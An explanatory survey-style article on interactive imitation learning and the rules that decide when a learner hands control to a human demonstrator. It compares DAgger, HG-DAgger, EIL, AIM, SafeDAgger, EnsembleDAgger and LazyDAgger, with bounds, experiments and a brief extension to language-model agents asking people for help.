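# When interactive imitation learners should hand control back to the demonstrator

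## Why a learner that imitates a person needs a rule for giving back control

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task by copying someone who can already do it. The demonstrator (called the "expert", "supervisor" or "mentor" in some papers) supplies the example. The learner is the policy being trained, a function that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify, and driving is the standard example. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace its use in driving to ALVINN, a small neural network from the late 1980s that turned a camera image and a range-finder reading into a steering angle.

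In interactive imitation learning, the demonstrator stays available while the learner acts, and control can pass between them in the middle of a drive. A handover passes control from the learner to the demonstrator, and a return of control passes it back. So there must be a rule for who is driving at every moment. The learner needs a second driver because of the way plain copying fails.

### How copying goes wrong

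A learner that steers a car might take an image from a front-facing camera and output a steering angle. Behavioural cloning trains it by supervised learning. A person drives, a recorder stores each image with the angle the person chose, and a training algorithm adjusts the learner until its angles match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

But a steering angle affects the next image, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one message doesn't affect which message arrives next. Suppose the learner takes a bend slightly too wide. The camera now shows the kerb closer than in any of the person's recordings, so the learner's next angle is little better than a guess, and the car may drift further. In this process, called compounding error, small mistakes lead the learner into states the demonstrator never showed, where it makes larger ones.

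*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a small drone flying through woodland. The pilots steered clear of trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was less exact and headed toward trees at closer range than any pilot had, where it needed a hard turn that was missing from the data.

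More recordings of the same kind do not help much. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a learner to copy a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and found that it did not improve as they added laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

They also state how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a drive, and let each step cost between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for a step spent off the road). Let ε be the chance that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured on the states the demonstrator visits. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

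J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because a first mistake can come at any of T steps, each with a chance of about ε, and can spoil up to T steps of driving. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. A drive of 100 steps cannot cost more than 100 in total, so the bound gives no guarantee for a learner that agrees with the demonstrator 99 times in 100. The actual cost can be lower than the bound. If every step carried an independent 1% chance of a mistake, and the first mistake ruined that step and all later ones, the expected cost would be about 37. That is still high for a learner with 99% accuracy, and on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

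### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the demonstrator's answers in the situations that the learner's own driving produces. Each round has four steps.

1. **Mix the policies.** At each time step a weighted coin toss decides whose action the car carries out: the demonstrator's with probability β, the learner's with probability 1 − β. Typically β is 1 in the first round, which makes that round an ordinary demonstration. It then shrinks from round to round, or drops straight to 0.
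2. **Label every visited state.** The demonstrator gives the action he or she would have taken in each state the car reached, whoever was driving at the time.
3. **Aggregate the data.** The new pairs of state and action join those from all earlier rounds.
4. **Retrain.** The algorithm fits a new learner to the whole collection, and the next round begins with it.

After the last round, the algorithm keeps whichever learner scored best on validation. In Super Tux Kart, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

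The corresponding bound is

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with T. The error ε_N belongs to the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the states collected over all N rounds. To find u, let the learner take one wrong action, let the demonstrator drive from then on, and ask how much more the rest of the drive costs than if the demonstrator had made that choice too. The largest such difference is u. With T = 100 and ε_N = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 1 plus the constant if u = 1, and 5 plus the constant if u = 5. If u = 100, the allowance is back at 100 and DAgger guarantees nothing that cloning did not.

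u measures how much harm a mistake does if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road, u is small because a person can correct a drift within seconds. On a mountain road with no barrier, u may be close to T, and a handover helps only if it comes before the mistake.

Using 0.01 in both formulas makes DAgger look somewhat better than it should, because its error includes states the learner has strayed into, where the right action may be harder to learn. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, built a simulated task in which a simple cloned learner matched its demonstrator and a DAgger-trained one never did. DAgger kept sending the learner into a region with different dynamics, and no single linear policy could fit both regions.

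Later theory has also revised the case against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the log loss, which penalises a learner for giving low probability to the demonstrator's action. They assume that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. If the demonstrator is also deterministic and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's grows only in proportion to T. No interactive method can improve on that without further assumptions.

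A car with one camera probably doesn't meet the assumption, because its demonstrator can also check the mirrors and hear a siren. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found in its experiments that cloning's error depended strongly on task length, and DAgger's error less so. The paper suggests that the underlying cause is more a mismatch between what the learner can represent and what the expert does than a shortage of samples.

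Steering is also difficult because two drivers almost never choose exactly the same angle, so counting exact agreements is of little use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some control problems of this kind, the error of any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on demonstrations grows exponentially with T, even when the system itself damps small disturbances. The result may not apply to more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time. The argument for keeping a demonstrator involved is therefore weaker than the T² bound suggests for some tasks, but it remains good for steering from a camera.

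### Labelling from the passenger seat

DAgger requires many labels from its demonstrator. Training for 20 rounds of 1,000 data points each takes about 20,000 steering labels for a single race track. Zhang and Cho point out that the demonstrator must label every state collected, which soon exhausts a human driver.

The labels are also worse than the ones a person produces while driving. From the second round on, the system recorded the drone pilots' joystick commands but did not carry them out. Because the pilots could not feel the drone respond, they turned too hard and reacted late to its movements. The researchers had to draw a line on the screen to show where each command would lead, and replay the footage at a third of its speed.

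Laskey and colleagues measured the effect in a pilot study. Ten people taught a robot arm to push one object clear of its neighbours, using 60 runs for each policy. The policies succeeded about 60% of the time when people steered the arm in every run, and about 40% of the time when they steered for 20 runs and labelled the other 40 afterwards from video. Five of the participants then tried to reproduce their own steering through the labelling screen. The two sets of commands correlated at 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. Bad labels may not explain the whole gap, because the robot also strayed into harder states during the labelled runs.

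Using a coin toss to decide when the person has control causes its own problems. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that when control switches from one step to the next, the car seems to respond with a lag. People then overcorrect, as aircraft pilots sometimes do when their corrections cause an oscillation, and the learner copies the overcorrections. A half-trained policy is also doing much of the driving. The drone team let its pilots take over or force an emergency landing when a crash looked likely. This was already a handover rule, though nobody had written down when it applied.

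### The decisions a gate makes

The gate is the rule that determines who is in control at each step. DAgger's gate chooses at random, regardless of what is on the road. Later methods make the choice depend on the situation.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses separate functions to decide when to hand control to the demonstrator and when to return it to the learner. The "switch-to-human" function receives the current state and the learner's proposed action. Because the demonstrator has not acted yet, it has to predict whether they would object. The "continue-with-human" function runs while the demonstrator is in control, so it can compare the demonstrator's action with the learner's directly. It returns control once the squared distance between the two actions is at or below a set threshold.

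Both decisions affect the burden on the demonstrator. A gate that hands over at the start of a bend and takes control back halfway round recreates the rapid switching of the coin toss, and *LazyDAgger* (2021) proposes counting such context switches to measure that burden. Timing also affects the training data, and *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the moment of takeover as a key factor in the quality of the supervision a learner receives. If the person takes the wheel when two tyres are already on the verge, the data will show an emergency recovery instead of the ordinary correction that an earlier takeover would have recorded.

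The remaining decision is what the learner does while it waits. In the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, the demonstrator acts in the same time step as the request, so the learner never has to wait, but cars on real roads do. The safety specialist Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025), after a power cut in San Francisco that December, that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for a "confirmation check". They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already jammed streets. Stopping to wait is a sensible default for one car on a quiet street, but it becomes a hazard when many cars do it at busy junctions.

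### Who operates the gate

In human-gated control, the person watches and decides when to take over. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, for example, the driver turned the wheel to take control and pressed a button to give it back. In learner-gated control, called "robot-gated" in robotics papers, the learner decides when to ask the person to take over.

A human gate benefits from human judgement about what is dangerous, but it requires constant attention. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) object in *ThriftyDAgger* that this cannot scale to a few people supervising a large fleet. A learner gate frees the person until a request arrives, but it relies on the learner's estimate of its own difficulties. Cai and colleagues show how such an estimate can fail in two simulated drives, using a common measure of the learner's uncertainty. In one, the car in front swerved right and the human driver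 judged that a takeover was needed, but the measure gave no warning. In the other, the measure triggered a request for help on a curve that the learner could already handle.

### Agents that can ask a question

The same decision now arises in software. A language-model agent works through a task by calling tools, such as one that opens a file or runs a command, and uses each result to pick the next call. One of those tools may send a question to a person and pause the work until a reply comes. An agent with such a tool has a learner gate, because at each step it can either carry on or ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on millions of interactions between people and agents, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is working autonomously for longer.

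An agent can fill some of the gaps it meets by looking something up. Others, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, are questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, an agent told to delete the old backups may find two folders that fit the description, one of them in use. A gap or conflict that the agent cannot resolve without a person is a blocker. If the agent never pauses, it may delete the wrong folder, but pausing at every doubt would take away most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

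Hoque and colleagues assume that human and robot share the same set of actions, so a person who takes over simply drives, as in the car. But the person an agent consults usually types a sentence and leaves the controls alone, much as Waymo's staff confirm a reading of a junction without steering through it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that asking for help works only if people can answer the question and the robot can turn the reply into actions. A rule like that of Cai and colleagues doesn't work with a typed answer, because it returns control by comparing the learner's action with the demonstrator's, and the person has not performed one.

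## HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to take over

HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to take control and when to give it back. Kelly and colleagues built it on the assumption that people give better labels when they control the car for an uninterrupted stretch than when random switching repeatedly takes control away from them.

### The loop

The algorithm first trains a learner by behavioural cloning on ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, the learner drives while the person watches. When the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take control, steer back to safety and then hand control back. The software cannot retake control before then. The system records training data only while the person is driving, then adds them to the earlier data and retrains the learner, as DAgger does.

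Kelly and colleagues call the states that the person considers safe the permitted set, P. Their gate g(x) is 1 when the current state x lies outside P and 0 when it lies inside, so the car carries out the action

g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o),

where π_H is the person's policy and π_N is the learner's. The person responds to the full situation x, but the learner receives only o, the part of it that the sensors pick up. P exists only in the person's head. The person can therefore react to a child on the pavement without anyone having programmed a rule for it, but nobody can run this gate without the person.

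### A threshold for doubt

HG-DAgger also produces an estimate of where the finished learner will drive badly. The learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to do the same job, and each network proposes its own steering angle and speed. The proposals nearly coincide in situations that the training data cover well and spread out in situations they cover thinly. Kelly and colleagues define the learner's doubt as

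d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂,

where C is the covariance matrix of the proposals and its diagonal holds the variance of each output. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

That number is useful only with a threshold for how much doubt is too much. EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method, let the learner act only while its doubt stayed below a threshold, but included no procedure for choosing it. HG-DAgger logs the learner's doubt each time the person takes over, and sets the threshold τ to the mean of the last quarter of the log. After 40 takeovers, for example, τ would be the average of the last ten entries. The earlier entries are left out because they come from half-trained learners that behaved less like the final one.

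τ plays no part in the handovers, which the person controls throughout training. Kelly and colleagues use it afterwards to assess the finished learner, and suggest that a later system could use it to switch to a more cautious controller. As a rule for calling the person, it would have an obvious weakness. Because τ is an average, some of the takeovers behind it happened at lower doubt, and a gate set at τ would have missed them.

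### The driving study

The learner had to weave between stationary cars, spaced roughly every 30 metres on a two-lane, one-way road. It received seven numbers, including speed, heading and the distance to the nearest car in each lane. Behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all began with the same learner, trained on 10,000 labels, and then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer because by then the person seldom had to take over.

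In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and road departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. It randomly chose which steps would use the person's action, 85% of them in the first round but only about 44% in the fifth. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag had begun to make the person's labels worse, although they did not test this separately.

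They then checked the threshold by starting the trained learner in some states with doubt below τ and others with doubt above it. Both groups came from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds, so that neither contained hopeless cases.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per metre | Road departures per metre | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below τ | 0.607 × 10⁻³ | 0.607 × 10⁻³ | 1.63 s |
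| Above τ | 7.533 × 10⁻³ | 12.092 × 10⁻³ | 3.74 s |

That is about one collision every 1,650 metres from the low-doubt states and one every 130 metres from the high-doubt states. In a second check, on 40 obstacle layouts, τ was close to the best possible threshold for separating free road from obstacles and verges. Raising τ by a fairly small factor made dangerous places count as safe.

The researchers also trained and tested learners on a real car, using simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car while a second driver, who could see the obstacles, drove with an extra wheel and pedals. Over five layouts, the cloned learner had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger learner had one of each, and the HG-DAgger learner had none. The HG-DAgger learner's steering was also closer to the human driver's. Kelly and colleagues caution that the small amount of data limits the statistical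 significance of these results, and treat them mainly as a sign that the method deserves more real-world testing.

The collision rates imply that the cloned and DAgger learners each drove only about a kilometre. A learner that averages one collision per kilometre would drive a kilometre without one about 37% of the time. HG-DAgger's lack of collisions could therefore easily be luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for why it had fewer departures than the cloned learner, which had six.

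### What the person reveals by doing nothing

HG-DAgger does not train on the stretches where the person let the learner drive. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, argue that this wastes information. The learner's driving is presumably good enough whenever the person leaves it alone, even if the person would have steered a little differently, and when the person takes over, something in the last few moments was bad.

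Their method, EIL, learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the learner always picks the cheapest action. Each drive puts constraints on that cost, with B as the line between good enough and bad:

- **Steps well before a takeover** count as good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- **Steps just before a takeover** count as bad, so Q(s, a) > B. In the experiments with a one-tenth-scale car, these were the last 15 steps, or about three metres.
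- **Steps under the person's control** are examples to copy, so the person's action must cost less than any alternative.

HG-DAgger learns only from the actions the person demonstrates. Spencer and colleagues construct a small case where this fails. It amounts to a junction where turning left leads to trouble and turning right avoids it. When the learner turns left, the person takes over and shows the way out, but HG-DAgger records only the way out and not which turn to take at the junction. A learner that always turns left and then copies the escape perfectly makes no error on this data, yet it needs the person to take over on every drive. The 10,000 ordinary driving labels in Kelly and colleagues' study would probably have covered such a junction, so the problem is likely to be worst when there are few initial demonstrations.

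Spencer and colleagues tested HG-DAgger and EIL on a right turn, starting each with a single example drive. HG-DAgger needed less help, reaching collision-free driving after 223 samples of human control, compared with 311 for EIL. But its steering was jerkier, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of how sharply the steering angle changed, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. Most of HG-DAgger's data came from abrupt recoveries, which the learner reproduced.

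How readily the person takes over also affects learning. In simulation, a demonstrator that took over at the slightest fault kept the learner out of situations it needed to experience, and one that rarely took over gave it too little to learn from. The best results came from demonstrators between these extremes. In a separate racing game, a demonstrator that judged similar-looking states inconsistently limited how well both EIL and HG-DAgger could perform.

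Real people may decide when to take over based on the robot's recent progress, without judging individual actions at all. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. They scored the robot's actions against a separately trained reference policy, and the actions that people interrupted scored almost the same as those they let pass. People tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress on the task or had started to slip back.

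So when a person lets a step pass, they may be waiting to see what happens next, and the mistake that led to a takeover may have happened well before it. EIL's window of bad steps allows for some delay, but only if the window is about the right length. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were worse than human demonstrations, which weakens the case for treating every takeover as an example to copy. Driving may differ from these tasks, since a single swerve on a motorway can require an immediate response.

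### The cost of watching

The main objection to HG-DAgger is that the person must watch constantly and react fast. Kelly and colleagues accept part of this in a footnote, where they say the method does not suit tasks in which the person cannot quickly spot danger and respond to it. Anyone who watches a coding agent in order to interrupt it must be similarly attentive.

People do react late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised simulated cars in traffic. Sometimes they missed the moment to take over, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited in case the car recovered. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

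Zhu and colleagues measured how delays in taking over affect learning, using a simulated humanoid robot. The robot is too hard for people to control, so a computer policy served as the demonstrator. They trained HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size that differed in how late the demonstrator stepped in. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

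Delay can do even more harm when a method also learns from the person's inaction. On a simulated highway, EIL crashed or left the road in every run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to EIL counting steps as good after the trouble had begun. Their method, which has the person rate afterwards how late each takeover was, crashed or left the road in 34% of runs. EIL did about as well as HG-DAgger on a roundabout and at an intersection, so the highway result does not show that it always fails when people are slow.

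Taking over too early also makes training less effective, because much of the demonstration then covers things the learner can already do. *TimelyDAgger* compared six fixed takeover times on a simulated drawer task, using the same number of demonstrator actions for each. After retraining, the learner succeeded 42% of the time if the demonstrator had taken over immediately and 78% if it had waited until step 80.

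### AIM: asking where a person would have stepped in

Cai and colleagues designed the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) to keep the person's judgement without requiring constant watching. The demonstrator supervises the first one or two drives, much as in HG-DAgger. AIM then learns to predict when the demonstrator would step in, and uses the prediction to operate a learner gate. From then on, the demonstrator must stay available but need not watch.

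The prediction comes from a proxy value function, Q(s, a). A high value means that the demonstrator would probably object to action a in state s, whereas value functions normally estimate future reward.

The first uses states in which the demonstrator was driving. The demonstrator's action gets a target of −1. The algorithm computes what the current learner would do in the same state. If the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a limit ε, the learner's action gets a target of +1, and otherwise it gets no target. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions get a +1, so the values drift down towards −1.

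The second part extends the prediction to states where the demonstrator never took over. It pulls the value of each step towards 0.99 times the highest value available at the next step. If a step has a value of 1, meaning a takeover is almost certain, this rule alone would give the step ten moves earlier a value of about 0.90. AIM can therefore request help before the mistake happens. When Cai and colleagues removed this part, the success rate in their driving test fell from 82% to 57%.

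AIM requests help when the value of the learner's intended action exceeds the 95th percentile of values across the states stored from the learner's own driving. It recalculates this threshold throughout training.

Cai and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold on uncertainty cannot do the same. Ensemble disagreement mostly reflects how familiar a state is, and a learner can be familiar with a bend and still take it badly. A fixed threshold may also keep triggering requests for help in places the learner has since mastered. On a straight test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM requested help only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps, and nowhere after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger, which requests help in unfamiliar or risky states, was still doing so near the obstacles at that point.

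The complaint about fixed thresholds applies to EnsembleDAgger, whose threshold stayed at 0.001 in the driving tests. It applies less well to ThriftyDAgger, which Cai and colleagues ran with percentile thresholds that it updated during training. AIM's advantage over ThriftyDAgger more likely comes from what AIM measures. AIM's own percentile rule also has a drawback, because about 5% of the stored states lie above the threshold however good the learner becomes. Requests can stop only if the states the learner now meets score lower than many of the stored ones.

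The main tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles, and MiniGrid, where the learner finds its way through a series of doors while seeing only a small patch of the map. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the demonstrator's involvement.

| Method | MetaDrive success | Demonstrator actions used | MiniGrid success | Demonstrator actions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
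| Behavioural cloning | 33% | 2,000 | 1% | 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 900 | 20% | 200 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 38% | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 42% | 2,000 |
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 63% | 400 |
| Demonstrator alone | 84% | – | 78% | – |

AIM beat the other learner-gated methods with no more help than they had. Its comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how the demonstrator's attention is counted. Every step that the demonstrator watched counted against HG-DAgger's budget, so its training in MetaDrive ended after 2,000 steps of driving. For AIM, only steps under the demonstrator's control counted, and it trained on 7,700 steps in all. This way of counting is reasonable if attention is the scarce resource, but the comparison does not show that AIM picks better moments for a takeover than a watching person would.

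The demonstrator was also a neural network rather than a person, and it took over during the first drives whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. AIM was therefore learning to predict a rule that closely matched its own training targets. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study reacted instead to stalled progress over several steps, and one or two drives may not be enough to learn that pattern.

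*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study on a related problem. Twenty people supervised a real robot exploring outdoors while also checking its labels for objects it had detected. Each person worked for ten minutes without alerts, ten with alerts from fixed rules and ten with alerts from a learned policy, in random order. The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for ten seconds. The learned policy was trained to account for whether the robot could make progress alone and whether help was likely to be useful.

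With the learned policy, the robot explored 678 square metres on average, against 596 with fixed rules and 569 without alerts. The learned policy issued 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rules. People reported the heaviest workload without alerts and the lightest with the learned policy, which supports the objection to constant watching. However, participants helped by placing waypoints on a map, and the robot was not learning to imitate them. The fixed rules also measured movement and new ground covered, so the results support learned alerts over a simple stall detector but do not test Cai and colleagues' argument about uncertainty.

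## SafeDAgger to LazyDAgger, which ask when they predict disagreement

AIM's central idea, a model that predicts when the demonstrator would object, goes back to SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2016). SafeDAgger hands control to the demonstrator when a small classifier predicts that the learner and the demonstrator would choose clearly different actions. EnsembleDAgger adds a check on how familiar the situation is, and LazyDAgger changes the rule for giving control back to the learner.

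### SafeDAgger's safety classifier

Let a_L be the learner's action in some state and a_D the demonstrator's. The action discrepancy is

δ = ‖a_L − a_D‖².

SafeDAgger calls a state unsafe if δ is greater than a threshold τ, and safe otherwise. In recordings of the demonstrator's driving, both actions are available, so the algorithm can compute δ and label every image. It then trains a classifier to predict the label from the image alone. On the road, the classifier can run at every step without consulting the demonstrator. The same arrangement later appears in a trained monitor for coding agents.

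Zhang and Cho set τ at 0.0025, so two drivers count as disagreeing when their steering angles differ by more than 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range from −1 to 1. At the start, this threshold classified about a fifth of the training images as unsafe.

Zhang and Cho argue that a network can predict the learner's mistakes, even though the learner itself can't avoid them, because recognizing a dangerous situation is easier than steering out of it. The classifier may only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. The images it flagged as unsafe did tend to show other cars or the start of a sharp bend.

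After an initial period of behavioural cloning, each round of SafeDAgger has three steps:

1. **Drive with the classifier as the gate.** The learner drives in states the classifier considers safe, and the demonstrator drives in the others.
2. **Keep only the unsafe states.** The algorithm adds these to the training data with the demonstrator's actions and discards the rest.
3. **Retrain both networks.** The classifier needs retraining too, because the learner's weak spots change as it improves.

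The second step keeps only the states in which the demonstrator was driving. A human demonstrator would therefore produce the labels while driving instead of while watching the learner drive.

### The racing results

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The learner saw only the image from a front camera. The demonstrator was a program that could read the positions and speeds of all the cars directly.

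The classifier was useful even before any interactive training. A cloned learner drove the test tracks perfectly when the classifier could call in the demonstrator, who drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly alone. DAgger's learner improved much more slowly, although both methods added 30,000 examples in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third.

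This comparison is good evidence that a learner learns more from difficult examples than from random ones, but weaker evidence that selecting difficult examples saves labels. DAgger collected up to 390,000 examples per round and kept a random selection, and Zhang and Cho count a label for every example DAgger collected. But one could pick 30,000 random examples first and label only those.

The figure of 7.11% also doesn't show how often control switched, which matters for a human demonstrator. The simulator made 30 decisions per second, so the demonstrator drove for about 128 of the 1,800 steps in each minute. Those steps could be one stretch of about four seconds or more than a hundred separate takeovers of a thirtieth of a second each, which a program could manage but a human driver could not.

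To address the need for warning, Zhang and Cho trained the classifier in one extra run to predict disagreement one second ahead, and saw a similar trend. Later work has not taken this much further. According to *TimelyDAgger*, research on learner-gated methods focuses on whether help is needed and rarely examines the timing of the takeover separately.

### EnsembleDAgger's second test

A single threshold treats disagreements of the same size alike. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, object that a robot in the middle of an empty room can safely deviate much further from the demonstrator's action than a robot beside a wall can. Any fixed τ will be too strict in the first case, too lax in the second, or both.

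Ideally, the permitted discrepancy would shrink as the robot approached danger, but a learner trained only on demonstrations has no direct measure of danger. Menda and colleagues use familiarity as a proxy for safety. Demonstrators usually stay well away from failure, so their recordings contain few states close to it. An unfamiliar state is therefore more likely to be dangerous.

EnsembleDAgger measures familiarity with an ensemble, as HG-DAgger does. The learner may act only if it passes two tests:

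‖ā_L − a_D‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā_L is the average of the actions that the networks propose, σ² is their variance, and χ is the limit on it. The discrepancy test alone would let the learner act in a strange place where it happened to agree with the demonstrator. The variance test alone would permit any action, however different from the demonstrator's, in a familiar place.

EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy test compares the learner's action with the demonstrator's actual action, whereas SafeDAgger predicts whether the two would differ. In this form, EnsembleDAgger makes training safer but saves little work for the demonstrator, who must supply an action whenever the variance is low. Cai and colleagues turned it into a proper learner gate for their driving tests by using the variance to trigger the handover to the demonstrator and the discrepancy to decide when to return control to the learner.

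Menda and colleagues first compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to bring to rest. A pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so they could map every state in which each test let the learner act. They adjusted the thresholds so that the permitted regions were equal in area. The variance test permitted states close to the training data. The discrepancy test permitted scattered patches, many of them dangerous, where the learner's output happened to match the demonstrator's, with no assurance about the next step.

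They then fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated the experiment 30 times. A failure meant the pendulum had left the region from which the demonstrator could recover it. The variance test had no failures in any of the six rounds, while the discrepancy test had some at both thresholds tried. The comparison somewhat favors the variance test, because at these settings it let the learner act in far fewer states. However, it also produced the better learner, so it didn't avoid failures by preventing the learner from gaining experience.

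The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. It has no clear failure state, so Menda and colleagues used the joint score of learner and demonstrator during training as a rough measure of safety. For the same loss of joint score, the variance test produced a better learner than the discrepancy test. Requiring both tests gave the highest joint scores, as expected of the strictest rule, but it produced a better learner than the variance test at only one of the five settings tried, and only slightly. The main reason to require both tests is therefore safety during training.

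### LazyDAgger's two thresholds

SafeDAgger uses the same classifier to decide when to hand control to the demonstrator and when to return it to the learner. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the disagreement is over, the learner gets control back too early and soon has to ask again. *LazyDAgger*, from the Berkeley group that later built ThriftyDAgger, makes three changes to prevent this.

LazyDAgger still hands control to the demonstrator when the classifier predicts a discrepancy of at least β_H. Its first change is to use the demonstrator's actual action to decide when to hand control back, as AIM later did. The learner regains control only when the measured discrepancy between its action and the demonstrator's falls below β_R.

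The second change is to set β_R lower than β_H. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching on and off repeatedly. Suppose β_H is 10 and β_R is 1, and the discrepancy falls from 12 to 9 and then rises to 11. With a single threshold of 10, the learner would regain control at 9 and lose it at 11, but with two thresholds the demonstrator stays in control throughout. In the simulated tests, β_R was a tenth of β_H for two of the robots and half of it for the third.

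The third change adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions before the robot carries them out, but the training data contain the intended actions. The noise pushes the robot into neighbouring states, where the demonstrator shows how to correct the deviation. This may work better when the demonstrator is a program than when it is a person, who might overcorrect on noticing that the robot isn't moving as intended.

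### What a takeover costs

*LazyDAgger* also defines supervisor burden, the time that helping the robot takes from the demonstrator:

B = L·C + D.

C is the expected number of context switches in a run, counting both directions. D is the expected number of actions the demonstrator takes while in control. L is the latency of one switch, measured in units of the time one action takes. This latency covers putting down other work, taking the controls and understanding the situation.

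If a person takes over ten times for two actions each, there are 20 switches and 20 actions, for a burden of 20L + 20. If the person takes over twice for ten actions each, the burden is 4L + 20. The two burdens are equal when L is 0. When L is 5, they are 120 and 40.

LazyDAgger usually trades fewer switches for more actions, so whether it is cheaper than SafeDAgger depends on L. The two cost the same at the cutoff latency

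L* = (extra actions) / (switches saved),

and LazyDAgger is cheaper whenever L is higher than that.

The researchers compared the methods on three simulated walking robots, with trained programs as demonstrators. LazyDAgger reduced context switches by 79% on HalfCheetah, 56% on Walker2D and 46% on Ant. The cutoff latencies were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively. For a robot that takes ten actions per second, 7.6 actions last less than a second, and hardly anyone can stop other work and take over in that time. On Ant, SafeDAgger placed little burden on the demonstrator at low latency partly because it asked for too little help, and its learner performed worse than the others.

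Part of the reduction may come from a higher threshold for handing control to the demonstrator, rather than from the gap between the thresholds. The researchers set SafeDAgger's threshold by Zhang and Cho's rule, which marks about 20% of the initial data as unsafe. They started LazyDAgger's β_H at the same value, then tuned it upwards to reduce switching. They had to rerun the experiment for every new setting, and when the demonstrator is a person, those reruns add to the burden the method is meant to reduce.

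The LazyDAgger paper also tested two of the changes separately. Removing the noise lowered performance on all three robots. Using the classifier instead of the demonstrator's actual action to decide the return of control lowered performance on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Walker2D.

### Folding cloth

The researchers then had a real robot arm smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up with the workspace and fold it into a triangle. They trained the learner on 20 demonstrations and did not update it during the test. A person helped by clicking on an image to show where to grasp the cloth and which way to pull. The table gives each method's totals over ten attempts.

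| Method | Successes | Context switches | Person's actions | Robot's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

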